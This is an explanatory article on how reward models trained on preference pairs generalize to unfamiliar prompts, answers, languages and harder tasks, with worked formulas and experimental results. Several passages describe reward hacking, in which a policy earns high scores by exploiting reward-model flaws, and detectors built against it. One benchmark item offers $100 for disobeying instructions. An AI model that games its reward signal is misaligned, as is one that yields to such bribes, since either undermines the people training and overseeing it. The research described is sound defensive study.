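# How Reward Models Generalize to Unfamiliar Tasks, Domains and Languages

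## What reward models learn and what makes an input unfamiliar

A reward model is a language model trained to score answers. Given a prompt and an answer, it returns a number that estimates how highly people would rate the answer. Developers use this score in place of human judgment when asking a person to rate every answer would cost too much. Reward models are best known for their use in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that helped turn text predictors into assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

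Developers train a reward model on judgments of some prompts and answers, then use it to score others. A model trained on English chat may later score Python code, Turkish text, or a summary of a forty-page contract. Researchers call a difference between training inputs and later inputs a distribution shift. They call inputs that resemble the training data in-distribution and other inputs out-of-distribution. How well a reward model's judgments generalize depends a good deal on what its training determines and what it leaves undetermined.

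### From preference pairs to scores

Reward models are trained on preference pairs. Each pair is a prompt with two answers, one of which a person or another model marked as better. The better answer is called "chosen" and the other "rejected". Developers usually copy an existing language model and replace the final layers that predict the next word with a linear layer that has a single output (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*). The result is a scalar reward model. *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes it from two other types. A generative reward model writes out a judgment in words. An implicit reward model has no scoring layer, and its score comes from the probabilities that a preference-trained language model gives to the answer.

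Training a scalar reward model usually relies on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. Write r(x, a) for the score of answer a to prompt x. The probability that a beats b is then

P(a beats b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose answer a scores 1.2 and answer b scores 0.2. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a person prefers a. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice, which is 0.31 if the person chose a and 1.31 if they chose b. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss. The adjustment is larger when the model was more wrong, in proportion to the probability it gave to the rejected answer (0.27 if the person chose a, 0.73 if they chose b).

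Adding 100 to both scores makes them 101.2 and 100.2, but the difference is still 1, so the probability and the loss don't change. The same holds for any constant, even one that differs from prompt to prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) write this in *Poolwise* as r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x), where c is any function of the prompt alone. The reward functions r and r′ have the same loss on every pair and rank the answers to every prompt identically. So training on pairs teaches a model to order the answers to a given prompt, but it doesn't fix a common scale for comparing answers to different prompts.

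Other training methods do fix the scale. If people rate each answer, developers can train the model to reproduce those ratings, so a stray constant in its scores increases the training loss. Annotators could also compare answers to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory allows this, and argues that it can even improve the labels, because the two answers then tend to differ more in quality. Annotators still usually compare answers to the same prompt.

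Score levels can carry information, because one network with one set of weights scores every prompt and so cannot set each prompt's constant independently. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this with six released reward models and answers from HelpSteer, which people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. From each score they subtracted the model's average score on separate answers to the same prompt, which leaves every ranking within a prompt intact. Then they kept the top 30% of answers across all prompts. For all six models, including three trained only on pairs, these answers were worse than those selected by raw score, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The raw levels therefore carried information about which prompts had the better answers. But the pairwise loss does not train models to provide that information, so there is little reason to count on it once the inputs change.

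### What each use asks of the scores

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sorts the uses of reward models into three groups: choosing or guiding answers while a language model is running, preparing training data, and supplying the signal for reinforcement learning. The language model whose answers the reward model scores is called the policy.

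The simplest way to choose an answer is best-of-n, in which the policy produces n answers to one prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Only the ranking of those answers matters, so adding 100 to the score of every Turkish answer doesn't change which answer is kept when all n are in Turkish.

Filtering by a threshold is the opposite case. A developer with a large pile of machine-written answers to many prompts might keep every answer that scores above 1.0 and train on those. Say the answers to one prompt score 1.2 and 0.2, and the answers to a second prompt score 3.1 and 2.4. The filter keeps one answer to the first prompt and both answers to the second. Take 2 off the second pair, which changes nothing in the training loss, and the filter keeps one of each. The share of answers that pass, the acceptance rate, therefore depends on a quantity that pairwise training never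 pinned down. (A developer who keeps the best answer to each prompt avoids the problem, since that is best-of-n again.)

Reinforcement learning falls between the two. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Adding a constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt does not change the expected update, because the probabilities must sum to one and raising every score equally favors no answer. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, removes any such constant by subtracting the average score of a group of answers to the same prompt. The size of the gaps between scores does matter. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that when a reward model gives a policy's answers nearly equal scores, the gradient used to improve the policy is almost zero. A reward model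 could therefore rank answers in a new domain perfectly, and the policy could still learn very slowly there.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set a threshold that kept 30% of the answers in one half of HelpSteer. The same threshold kept 26 to 35% in the other half. On HelpSteer2, a later dataset of the same kind, it kept 46 to 60% for five of the six models. Some of that increase may be justified, since the answers in the two datasets come from different sources and different people rated them. The results show that acceptance rates do not transfer, but they don't establish that the extra answers were bad.

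*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) gives a cleaner demonstration by holding the answer fixed. A recent open reward model scored each answer under two prompts that differed only in a demographic detail. Answers that the policy had written for prompts mentioning a white person scored 0.331 higher under those prompts than under counterparts mentioning a black person. Answers written for the counterparts also scored higher under the "white" prompts, by 0.153. The part common to both figures is a prompt offset, which does not affect best-of-n, since best-of-n compares answers to the same prompt. The difference between the figures means that the reward model prefers answers tailored to the demographic detail in the prompt. This preference does affect comparisons within a prompt, where reinforcement learning can amplify it.

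Even without the offset problem, a score would not be the probability that an answer is correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that safety gates, which block any answer below some level of confidence, need an extra step to convert scores into calibrated probabilities. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. The 73% from the worked example is a measure of confidence, and on new inputs it can differ from the true rate even when the model still ranks answers correctly.

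### Three ways to be unfamiliar

Suppose a reward model is trained only on pairs of recipes written in response to users' requests, with the tastier-sounding recipe in each pair marked as better. An input can be unfamiliar to this model in three ways.

- **Prompt shift**: the requests change. Someone asks how to mend a bicycle puncture.
- **Response shift**: the requests stay the same and the answers change. People still ask for recipes, but the recipes now come in French, or from a newer policy that writes three times as much.
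- **Criterion shift**: what makes an answer better changes. The person asking has a nut allergy, and the tastier recipe is now the wrong one.

Using the reward model itself produces response shift. The more strongly reinforcement learning pushes a policy toward high scores, the more the policy writes answers unlike any that people labelled. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, defines a reward model's generalization gap as the difference between its prediction quality on the training distribution and on the optimized policy's answers.

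Criterion shift is harder to spot because the answers themselves can look ordinary. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for this problem, takes several answers on one subject in different styles and adds a prompt written for each. In an example about armed robbery, a terse, formal definition suits someone who wants the precise legal meaning, and a chatty explanation suits someone preparing a workshop for teenagers. Here the prompt indicates the criterion, so a reward model could use it to choose the right answer. If the annotators of a new dataset valued something else and no prompt mentions it, the model can't infer the new criterion from its input.

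Real transfers usually mix all three. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) compared common preference datasets and found large differences even among those with the same stated purpose. HelpSteer3 has much longer prompts and preferred answers than Anthropic's helpfulness data. Two harmlessness datasets differ in how they rank answers, one by safety and the other by several responsible-AI criteria at once. When a reward model's accuracy drops from one such dataset to another, the drop alone does not show which difference caused it.

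### Why some learning travels and some does not

A preference dataset is tiny next to the text that the underlying language model has already read. That earlier training, the pretraining, is the main reason to expect any transfer at all. Razin and colleagues give a simple account of how it could work. For each prompt and answer the language model computes a long list of numbers, its hidden representation h, and the scoring layer turns h into a score. Suppose training updates only that layer. Then one step on one preference pair changes the score of any other input by approximately

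η · g · ⟨h(new), h(chosen) − h(rejected)⟩,

where η is the step size, g measures how wrong the model was on the pair, and the angle brackets denote the inner product, which is large and positive when two lists of numbers point the same way. The new input's score rises if its representation resembles the chosen answer more than the rejected one. The actual words drop out of the formula. If pretraining has given similar representations to sentences with similar meanings, a lesson about one phrasing reaches phrasings that never appeared in the preference data.

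A small experiment supports this. Researchers wrote four answers expressing agreement and four expressing disagreement, trained reward models to prefer agreement, and then tested them on paraphrases. The scalar reward models ranked every pair of paraphrases correctly. Implicit reward models, whose scores depend on the particular words, ranked only about 2% correctly, which is far worse than guessing, because raising the score of one phrasing had lowered the score of its paraphrase.

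Larger tests gave less consistent results. Razin and colleagues trained scalar reward models on UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset, starting from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Average accuracy was 75.2% on held-out chat, 66.5% when the answers were paraphrased or in French or Spanish, and 62.1% on mathematics and code. Models trained on mathematics instead reached 97.1% on held-out problems but only 50.5% on chat and code, which is about chance. Good representations are evidently not enough if the preference data provides no signal along the direction that matters in the new domain. Implicit reward models did worse than scalar models on paraphrases but reached 72.0% on mathematics and code, better than the chat-trained scalar models, which further complicates the explanation.

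Shortcuts spread the same way. If chosen answers tend to be longer than rejected ones, then h(chosen) − h(rejected) contains some trace of length, and each update raises the score of long answers in general. The formula doesn't distinguish length from quality. Longer answers win more often in many datasets because, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, an answer with more information is more likely to contain what the annotator wanted. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) stresses that such cues do predict the chosen answer in the training data, so a model that relies on them makes no error that training could correct. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that because training minimizes the average loss over the whole dataset, a feature such as a polite tone or extensive detail can gain weight everywhere, including on prompts where it is irrelevant.

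A shortcut works in a new domain only if the correlation behind it also holds there. If the longer answer wins 65% of the training pairs, the rule "prefer the longer one" is right 65% of the time without any understanding of the answers. In a domain where the longer answer wins 40% of the time, perhaps because padding is a common fault there, the same rule does worse than chance. The share of pairs that the longer answer wins does differ between datasets, as *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* found for the harmlessness sets.

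### Reading the accuracy figures

Most evidence about reward models is reported as pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the model scores the preferred answer higher. Random guessing gets 50%. Some tests instead put one right answer among several wrong ones and count a success only if the right one scores highest. Guessing then succeeds 25% of the time with four answers and 10% with ten. Most of *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses four answers.

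Scores from these formats are not directly comparable. Suppose a model scores the right answer above any single wrong one 80% of the time. If its errors were independent, it would score the right answer above three wrong ones 51% of the time and above nine 13% of the time. The actual figures would usually be higher, because the same right answer is used in every comparison and the errors are therefore not independent. Even so, a drop from 80% to 50% between two tests may be due entirely to the number of answers.

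Lambert and colleagues note that reward models' accuracy on some older preference datasets tops out between 60 and 70%, because the annotators disagreed with one another.

RewardBench, from 2024, is one of two test sets that recur throughout the research. It contains 2,985 human-checked preference pairs in four sections: ordinary chat, chat with trick questions, safety, and reasoning (mathematics and code). In many pairs, one answer is better for a checkable reason, such as a bug in the rejected program.

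RM-Bench uses pairs of answers covering chat, mathematics, code and safety. It also varies the style of the answers, so a reward model may have to score a plain correct answer above a more polished wrong one.

Pairwise accuracy compares answers to the same prompt, so the offset c(x) does not affect it. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained matched reward models on HelpSteer ratings, with and without a loss term that ties each prompt's average score to its average rating. The models without the term had slightly higher pairwise accuracy, 76.1% against 75.3% at the larger of two sizes. But when selecting the top 30% of answers across prompts, they chose a set that was worse by 0.118 points on the 0 to 4 scale.

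## A summary-trained reward model given translated and scrambled text

Unfamiliar prompts usually come with unfamiliar answers, so separating their effects takes a deliberate experiment. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment of this kind in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They took a reward model from the OpenAssistant project, built on the 2021 language model DeBERTa, and tested it on Summarize From Feedback, a dataset in which each prompt contains an English text and the two answers are competing summaries of it. The reward model had trained on data of this kind, so the English pairs count as in-distribution.

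The researchers then ran the prompts, the answers or both through machine translation into French, German and Spanish, one language at a time. These are the averages over the three languages:

| Prompts | Answers | Pairwise accuracy | Expected calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.53% |
| Translated | English | 70.29% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.69% | 20.03% |
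| Translated | Translated | 64.44% | 19.8% |

Translating the prompts cost 2 points of accuracy and translating the answers cost 6.6. The reward model was only 22.3 points above chance to begin with, and translated answers removed about 30% of that margin. The choice of language made little difference: with translated answers, accuracy ran from 65.17% in German to 66.39% in Spanish. (The survey by Liu and colleagues gives 65.69% as the result of replacing words at random. In the original table it is the figure for translated answers.)

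Part of the asymmetry probably arises because both answers share one prompt, so if a French prompt lowers both scores equally, the ranking stays the same. Translating the answers, however, changes the text in which they differ. It may also blur whatever made one summary better, in which case some of the lost accuracy is due to the translation rather than the reward model. The reward model may also make little use of the prompt and mostly score how good a summary sounds.

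### Scrambled words

A second experiment is relevant to that last possibility. LeVine and colleagues altered the English text at each word with a set probability, by inserting a random word, deleting the word or replacing it. At 25%, a question about whether a relationship can be fixed became "whether this juryman vasty relationship can be trombidiid or not". They ran ten trials and raised the probability until the text was entirely random.

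Scrambling the answers again reduced accuracy more than scrambling the prompts. Even when the prompts were completely random, accuracy fell less than the researchers had expected. A summary can't be checked against random words, so the remaining accuracy must have come from the answers alone. The less flattering explanation therefore looks at least partly right for this reward model.

Scrambling lets LeVine and colleagues vary the size of a shift, though they don't claim that it resembles any shift found in practice. Translation affected the reward model about as much as scrambling 15% of the words, which puts it at the mild end of the range. They also note that at high scrambling rates the human label may no longer apply, because the better of two summaries may not still be better once most of its words are random.

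### Confidence lagged behind accuracy

The last column of the table measures calibration. The reward model's confidence in a ranking is the Bradley-Terry probability of the answer it scored higher, so it depends only on the gap between the two scores. To compute the expected calibration error, researchers sort the test pairs into bins by confidence, ten in this case. In each bin they take the difference between average confidence and accuracy, and then they average these differences, weighting each bin by its share of the pairs:

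ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) · |confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of pairs in bin m and n is the total number of pairs. Suppose one bin has 100 pairs with an average confidence of 65%, and the model ranks 60 of them correctly. Another bin has 100 pairs with an average confidence of 95%, and the model ranks 80 of them correctly. Confidence and accuracy differ by 5 points in the first bin and 15 in the second, so the expected calibration error is 10%.

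Somewhat surprisingly, the table shows that translating the prompts improved calibration. If the reward model was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error, which would be about 87% on English, 81% with translated prompts and 86% with translated answers. On this assumption, French prompts lowered confidence by 6 points and accuracy by only 2, which may explain the better calibration. French answers lowered accuracy by almost 7 points but confidence by only 1, so a developer monitoring confidence would have seen almost no change.

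LeVine and colleagues suspect that pretraining is responsible, though they did not test this. If the underlying language model was pretrained on many languages, it may represent a French summary much like an English one. The scoring layer would then set the scores of two French summaries about as far apart as usual, even though the gap is a worse guide to quality. Light scrambling could have a similar effect, because a summary with one word in seven scrambled still looks much like a summary.

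Under heavy scrambling the pattern reversed. Confidence dropped quickly enough to catch up with the fall in accuracy, and calibration ended up better than on untouched English. But good calibration does not make a model's rankings useful. A model that is 50% sure of every ranking and right half the time has a calibration error of zero, though its rankings are no better than chance.

### Do larger reward models also depend more on the answers?

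Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment on larger reward models, shifting prompts and answers separately in the same way. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, came closest. They studied four reward models for mathematics, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. A policy wrote several solutions to each problem and the reward model picked one, but the researchers tampered with what the reward model saw. The figures are the percentage of problems solved, averaged over four test sets:

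| Reward model | No selection | Full input | Question removed | Second half of solution removed | Wrong question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork 1.5B, best of 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 64.6 | 65.4 |
| Skywork 7B, best of 16 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.5 | 64.7 |
| Llama 8B scoring whole solutions, best of 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 32.6 | 24.0 |
| Llama 8B scoring each step, best of 8 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 29.7 | 23.2 |

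The two Skywork models fit the earlier result well, keeping most of their benefit without the question and losing nearly all of it without the second half of the solution. The Llama models fit it poorly. The one that scores whole solutions lost slightly more without the question than without half of the solution, and both did worse than no selection when given a question from a different problem.

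A missing prompt differs from a wrong one, though. LeVine and colleagues used translated prompts, which still match their summaries, and random ones, which match nothing in particular. A coherent question about something else contradicts the solution, and they did not test this. These four models also judge whether a solution is correct rather than which of two answers people prefer. The evidence that reward models depend more on answers than on prompts is therefore mixed beyond the original model.

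Even large reward models can lose accuracy when the wording of their input changes. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 kinds of edit to RewardBench, including paraphrases, typos, deleted words and translation into Spanish and back, and tested ten leading reward models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Accuracy fell substantially across models and types of edit. For a reward model that the researchers trained in the standard way, paraphrasing alone lowered accuracy on chat by 5 points, and all the edits together lowered it by 15.3.

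Many of these edits change both the prompt and the answers, so we can't tell from them which matters more. Others change only one. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the right and wrong solutions present the final result in different formats, and when Wu and colleagues swapped the formats, accuracy could fall from above 95% to 73%. They also edited prompts alone, for instance by shifting every letter 13 places along the alphabet. But these two changes are so different that we would learn little by comparing their effects about whether reward models depend more on the prompt or the answers.

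### Detecting unfamiliar inputs from the scores

If a reward model's confidence gives no warning, a developer needs some other signal. LeVine and colleagues wanted one that uses only the scores, since outsiders often can't see a reward model's internal activations or its training data. They borrowed the energy score from research on classifiers:

energy = −log(e^r₁ + e^r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two answers. Higher energy is supposed to mean a less familiar input. For scores of 2.0 and 0.5 the exponentials are 7.39 and 1.65, their sum is 9.04, and the energy is about −2.20. For scores of −1.0 and −1.5 the sum is 0.59 and the energy is about 0.53, so the second pair counts as less familiar.

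Adding 3 to both scores of the second pair makes them 2.0 and 1.5 and lowers the energy by 3, to −2.47. The second pair now counts as more familiar than the first, because the energy depends on the absolute level of the scores, which pairwise training does not determine.

Moving the method over from classifiers raises a second difficulty. A classifier has one output per category, and each output rises as the input looks more like that category's training examples, so low outputs everywhere suggest a strange input. A reward model's output is meant to rise with the quality of the answer, so two poor English summaries could easily have the same energy as two decent French ones.

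The method still worked to some extent. Its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher energy than a randomly chosen familiar one, was 63% for translated prompts, 73% for translated answers and 77% when both were translated. Guessing would give 50%. These figures are too low for an automatic filter. Assuming a companion measure is defined in the usual way, a threshold that accepts 95% of the English pairs also accepts about 60% of the fully translated ones. Using the reward model's confidence as the warning signal did worse on scrambled text, which makes sense because confidence changed little under mild shifts.

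### Detecting them from internal activations

A developer who can see inside the model has better options. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had already tried one at Anthropic. Their aim was to let an assistant turn away strange or harmful requests without first seeing examples of them. They fed ordinary requests for help into a language model and recorded the activations at one layer, which gives a long list of numbers x for each request. From these they computed the average μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. The distance of a new request from the familiar ones is then

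(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

known as the Mahalanobis distance. It measures each deviation against the normal variation in that direction. If familiar requests have a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 1 along another, a deviation of 5 adds 0.25 to the distance in the first case and 25 in the second. Bai and colleagues then subtracted a version of the same distance that ignores how the numbers vary together, so that the result reflects unusual combinations of activations.

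Using the best layer of a 52-billion-parameter model, the detector told harmful requests from ordinary ones with an AUROC of about 85%. Showing it ten harmful requests raised this to 94%. With those ten examples, even a 13-million-parameter model reached 86%, so a few examples helped more than making the model thousands of times larger. These figures aren't directly comparable to the 63% for translated prompts, because harmful requests differ from ordinary ones in content, while translation leaves the content unchanged. But the distance never uses the score, so it avoids the problem of the undetermined score level.

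Bai and colleagues measured distance only for prompts. More recent work measures the same kind of distance for answers, mostly to detect reward hacking, in which a policy earns high scores by exploiting flaws in the reward model without writing better answers. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) computes the Mahalanobis distance between a policy's answers and those it gave before reinforcement learning, and classifies statistically significant outliers as reward hacking.

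Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested whether such a signal improves the final choice of answer. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on a policy's typical answers. The network predicts less accurately on atypical answers, so they subtracted a multiple of its prediction error from the reward model's score. They tested this with an OpenAssistant reward model and best-of-n, which selects the highest-scoring answer, using up to 512 answers per problem. On grade-school mathematics, selection by the reward model's score alone peaked at 79.3% correct and fell to 71.5% at 512 answers, because a larger pool contains more odd answers that score well. With the penalty, accuracy at 512 answers was 81.1%.

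Yu and colleagues then tested the method on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, without retraining the small network. Selecting answers by score alone gave 1.7%, by score and penalty together 11.0%, and by penalty alone 22.1%. So on these unfamiliar tasks, it was best to ignore the reward model and take the most typical answer. However, the network learned what is typical from the policy's own answers to grade-school problems, which stood in for the reward model's training data.

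### Detecting them by disagreement

Another approach is to train several reward models and see where they disagree. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) varies the training data or the random starting point and treats a high standard deviation among the resulting scores as a sign that an answer is unfamiliar. The undetermined level can distort this measure too, because two reward models that rank every answer identically may give scores at different levels, and a standard deviation over raw scores would count that difference as disagreement.

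*RewardUQ* (2026) compares several such methods. As a remedy, the training loss for one of its ensembles includes a penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair. The penalty is zero when the scores are equal and opposite, so it pulls the average score of every training pair toward zero. Across the comparison, model size and the choice of starting model mattered most, and most earlier work would probably have done better to start from a model already tuned for reward modeling.

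A developer who already knows where a reward model is weak can train a detector for inputs from those areas. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) adds a second output to a reward model. This output labels whether each input comes from a category where the model ranks answers well, such as chat, or one where it ranks them badly, such as reasoning.

Some failures occur on text that hardly looks unfamiliar. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) takes pairs that a reward model ranks correctly and repeatedly rewrites them, keeping the meaning, until the ranking flips or 15 rounds have passed. The models tested include an 8-billion-parameter model from the recent Skywork-Reward-V2 series. To detect such failures, the paper uses sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations into a larger set of features, with only a few active at a time.

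## Reward models trained on easy tasks and tested on hard-to-judge ones

In the translation experiments, people had already decided which summary was better, but for some requests hardly anyone can tell which response is better. Most people can tell which of two grocery lists makes a healthier meal, but few could tell which of two research plans would do more for AI safety. A developer could train a reward model only on requests where people can judge the responses and hope that it applies the same criterion to the others. Checking whether it does would still require reliable judgments of responses to the harder requests.

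In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) used analogies to study how reward models generalize to hard-to-judge tasks. They trained reward models on one task and tested them on another, choosing tasks for which they had labels. They argue that if a reward model carries over from simple mathematics to university problems, it is more likely to carry over to even harder problems. They compare this to testing aircraft parts in a wind tunnel. They acknowledge that a model could do well on all of these tasks by imitating human judgment, which may not work on tasks beyond human ability.

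### How the tests were built

The researchers made 69 combinations of a training set and a test set, which fall into eight kinds:

| Kind of shift | Trained on | Tested on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | Python programming | US history |
| Difficulty | Easy visual puzzles | Hard visual puzzles |
| Answer quality | Poor answers against worse ones | Pairs of better answers |
| Similarity to internet text | Normal Python | Python with altered syntax |
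| Encoding | General instructions | Answers in Spanish |
| Context | Mathematics questions | Fiction about someone good at mathematics |
| Unwanted personas | General instructions | Instructions that offer $100 for disobeying |
| Spurious cues | Pairs where the better answer is shorter | Pairs where it is longer |

The first six kinds are large changes, while the last two test for particular mistakes. Several tests in the last two kinds distinguish following an instruction from writing what people usually write.

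Of the 68 datasets, ChatGPT generated 24 in full, 11 came from existing sources, and 33 mix the two. For most of the large changes, the researchers told ChatGPT to write rejected answers that don't follow the instruction but don't look obviously bad. An undergraduate who checked samples from seven datasets agreed with about 94% of the labels, except in a set of Reddit arguments labelled by upvotes, where agreement was 61%.

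The main reward model was a scalar model built on LLaMA-30B, a 2023 language model with about 30 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned it on about 650 pairs at a time using LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights.

A low score could mean that the criterion didn't carry over, or just that the model knows nothing about the subject. To tell these apart, Clymer and colleagues use three accuracies on the test set. S is the accuracy after training on the other task. T is the accuracy of the best method when it trains on the test task itself, which they treat as what the model is capable of. Z is the accuracy of the original language model, with no preference training, when it picks the answer whose words it finds more probable. (Text that a language model finds probable has low perplexity.) Then

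elicitation = S / T, and differential elicitation = (S − Z) / T.

### One shift handled well and one handled badly

After training on pairs of answers to Python problems, the reward model ranked answers about US history with 84% accuracy and 87% elicitation, which implies a capability of about 97%. (A caption elsewhere gives the accuracy as 90%.) The original language model was already right on about two-thirds of the history pairs before this training, judging by its lead over random guessing.

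In the badly handled shift, the reward model was trained on Raven matrices, puzzles in which the solver finds the rule behind a grid of figures, and tested on cognitive reflection questions, which have an intuitive but wrong answer. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. On one set of such questions, the puzzle-trained reward model was right 13.2% of the time, compared with 36.8% for the original language model and 100% for a model trained on the questions themselves. Differential elicitation is therefore (13.2 − 36.8) / 100, or about −24%, so training on the puzzles lowered accuracy. The 100% may overstate what the model could do beforehand, since fine-tuning can also teach a new skill.

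Results were mixed when the test problems were harder, or the answers better, than those in training. A reward model trained on easy Raven puzzles scored about 75% on hard ones, but one trained on easy programming problems did slightly worse on hard ones than the original language model. The shift in answer quality is perhaps the closest analogy to judging work beyond human level. After learning to tell poor answers from worse ones, the fine-tuned model usually picked the worse of two good answers. Its differential elicitation was 9%, compared with 38% for random guessing.

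Researchers still disagree about how far easy training data can replace hard data. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) describes one study of language models in which easy data worked almost as well, and others that favor hard data.

### What the reward models learned to reward

Clymer and colleagues conclude that their reward models did not reliably learn to evaluate instruction-following. A reward model trained on mathematics was 45.6% accurate on instructions that offered a reward for disobeying, compared with a capability of 91.9%. One trained on Python was 42.4% accurate on science questions that asked for a wrong answer, because it often favored the right answer.

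Their alternative explanation is that the reward models favor answers typical of internet text, such as those of an agreeable, helpful person. Across the 69 shifts, a reward model's accuracy correlated strongly (r = 0.7) with the accuracy of the original language model when it picked the more probable answer, and hardly at all with capability. The two made the same choice on 70% of test pairs, while the reward models were right on only 66%. That four-point gap depends on the mix of tests, many of which were designed to catch this mistake, so the tendency of both to fail on the same pairs is better evidence.

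This overlap needs explaining because the scoring layer starts out random, with no preference for probable text. The reward models may have learned to use probability as a cue, since the more probable answer was the better one in 78% of pairs in the training sets for the large changes. If so, reward models should rely on probability more when it is a more reliable cue in their training data, but Clymer and colleagues found only a weak relationship (r = 0.2). They think it more likely that features common in pretraining text are more salient to the model, so it learns to use them first, though they describe their evidence for this as weak.

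### Scoring with internal representations

If a language model already represents whether an answer follows an instruction, researchers might be able to read this directly from its activations. One method, mass mean shift, records the activations for chosen and rejected answers, averages each group and subtracts one average from the other to get a direction in activation space. To rank two new answers, it checks whether the difference between their activations points the same way.

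Mass mean shift averaged a differential elicitation of 12% on the 15 distribution shifts chosen for the final benchmark, compared with 4% for LoRA fine-tuning. Matching full capability would give 48%. Mass mean shift was also better calibrated, but fine-tuning was more accurate when the training and test data were alike, scoring 94% compared with 86%.

Almost all of mass mean shift's advantage over LoRA comes from two of the 15 shifts. In one, the better answer is always shorter in training and always longer in testing. LoRA scored 0% there and mass mean shift 63%, but random guessing scored 52%, since guessing beats a rule that is nearly always wrong. In the other, a test of sycophancy, LoRA scored −10% and mass mean shift 23%. On the remaining 13, the two methods are level on average. Mass mean shift was also near or below chance on six of the 15, so it seems to have avoided a couple of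 bad shortcuts without finding a general direction for instruction-following. (The scores for individual shifts average somewhat higher than the headline figures.)

### When two criteria fit the same pairs

Suppose that in every training pair, the answer that follows the instruction is also the one a helpful person would write. A reward model can then rank every pair correctly by either criterion, and more pairs of the same kind wouldn't show which one it uses. Unlike the undetermined constant in the scores, this ambiguity can change rankings, because the two criteria disagree when an instruction asks for something a helpful person wouldn't write.

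The argument doesn't work for probability taken literally, because picking the more probable answer gets 22% of the training pairs wrong, which is evidence against that criterion. It works better for the helpful-person criterion, but Clymer and colleagues didn't measure how well that criterion fits the training pairs, and it is vague enough to be consistent with many different mistakes.

If the pairs don't decide, something else must. A theorem by Razin and colleagues suggests what, under strong simplifications: the hidden representations h stay fixed, answers are one token long, and the model can fit the training data perfectly. Training then pulls the scoring layer toward the direction of the smallest set of weights u for which

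⟨u, h(chosen) − h(rejected)⟩ ≥ 1

on every training pair.

Suppose following the instruction moves the representation by 1 along one direction, and sounding like a helpful person moves it by 3 along another. In each training pair, the right answer does both and the wrong one does neither, so the difference is (1, 3), and the smallest u that scores the right answer 1 higher is (0.1, 0.3). In a test pair where the right answer follows the instruction but only the wrong one sounds like a helpful person, the difference is (1, −3). The right answer's score minus the wrong one's is then 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so the model picks the wrong answer. If the two sizes were swapped, it would pick the right one, because the model favors the criterion that pretraining represents more strongly.

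Adding a single conflicting pair to the training data changes the smallest u to (1, 0), which ignores how the answer sounds. Something like this happened in one of the sycophancy tests, where replacing about 6 of the 650 training pairs with test-like ones sharply improved accuracy. With length, however, the reward model kept scoring short answers higher even when 10% of its training pairs contradicted that rule, perhaps because it memorized the exceptions. Someone also has to label the conflicting pairs, which is easy for a $100 bribe but may be impossible for a research plan that no one can evaluate.

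### Changes of wording and changes of domain

By the same theorem, scalar reward models can rank words they never saw in training if their hidden representations are well organized, while implicit reward models stay at chance. This is consistent with the experiments on mathematics, in which scalar models trained on mathematics scored 98.8% on a second set of problems that Razin and colleagues classify as a change of wording, and implicit models scored 51.5%. Both types of model were near chance on chat and code. Scalar models trained on chat also lost more accuracy when the domain changed than when the wording did, though the difference was smaller than for those trained on mathematics.

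The gaps between scores, which slow reinforcement learning when they are smaller, followed the same pattern. Razin and colleagues divided each gap by the spread of the model's scores. For the scalar models trained on chat, the average was 1.01 on familiar chat, 0.98 after a change of wording and 0.81 after a change of domain.

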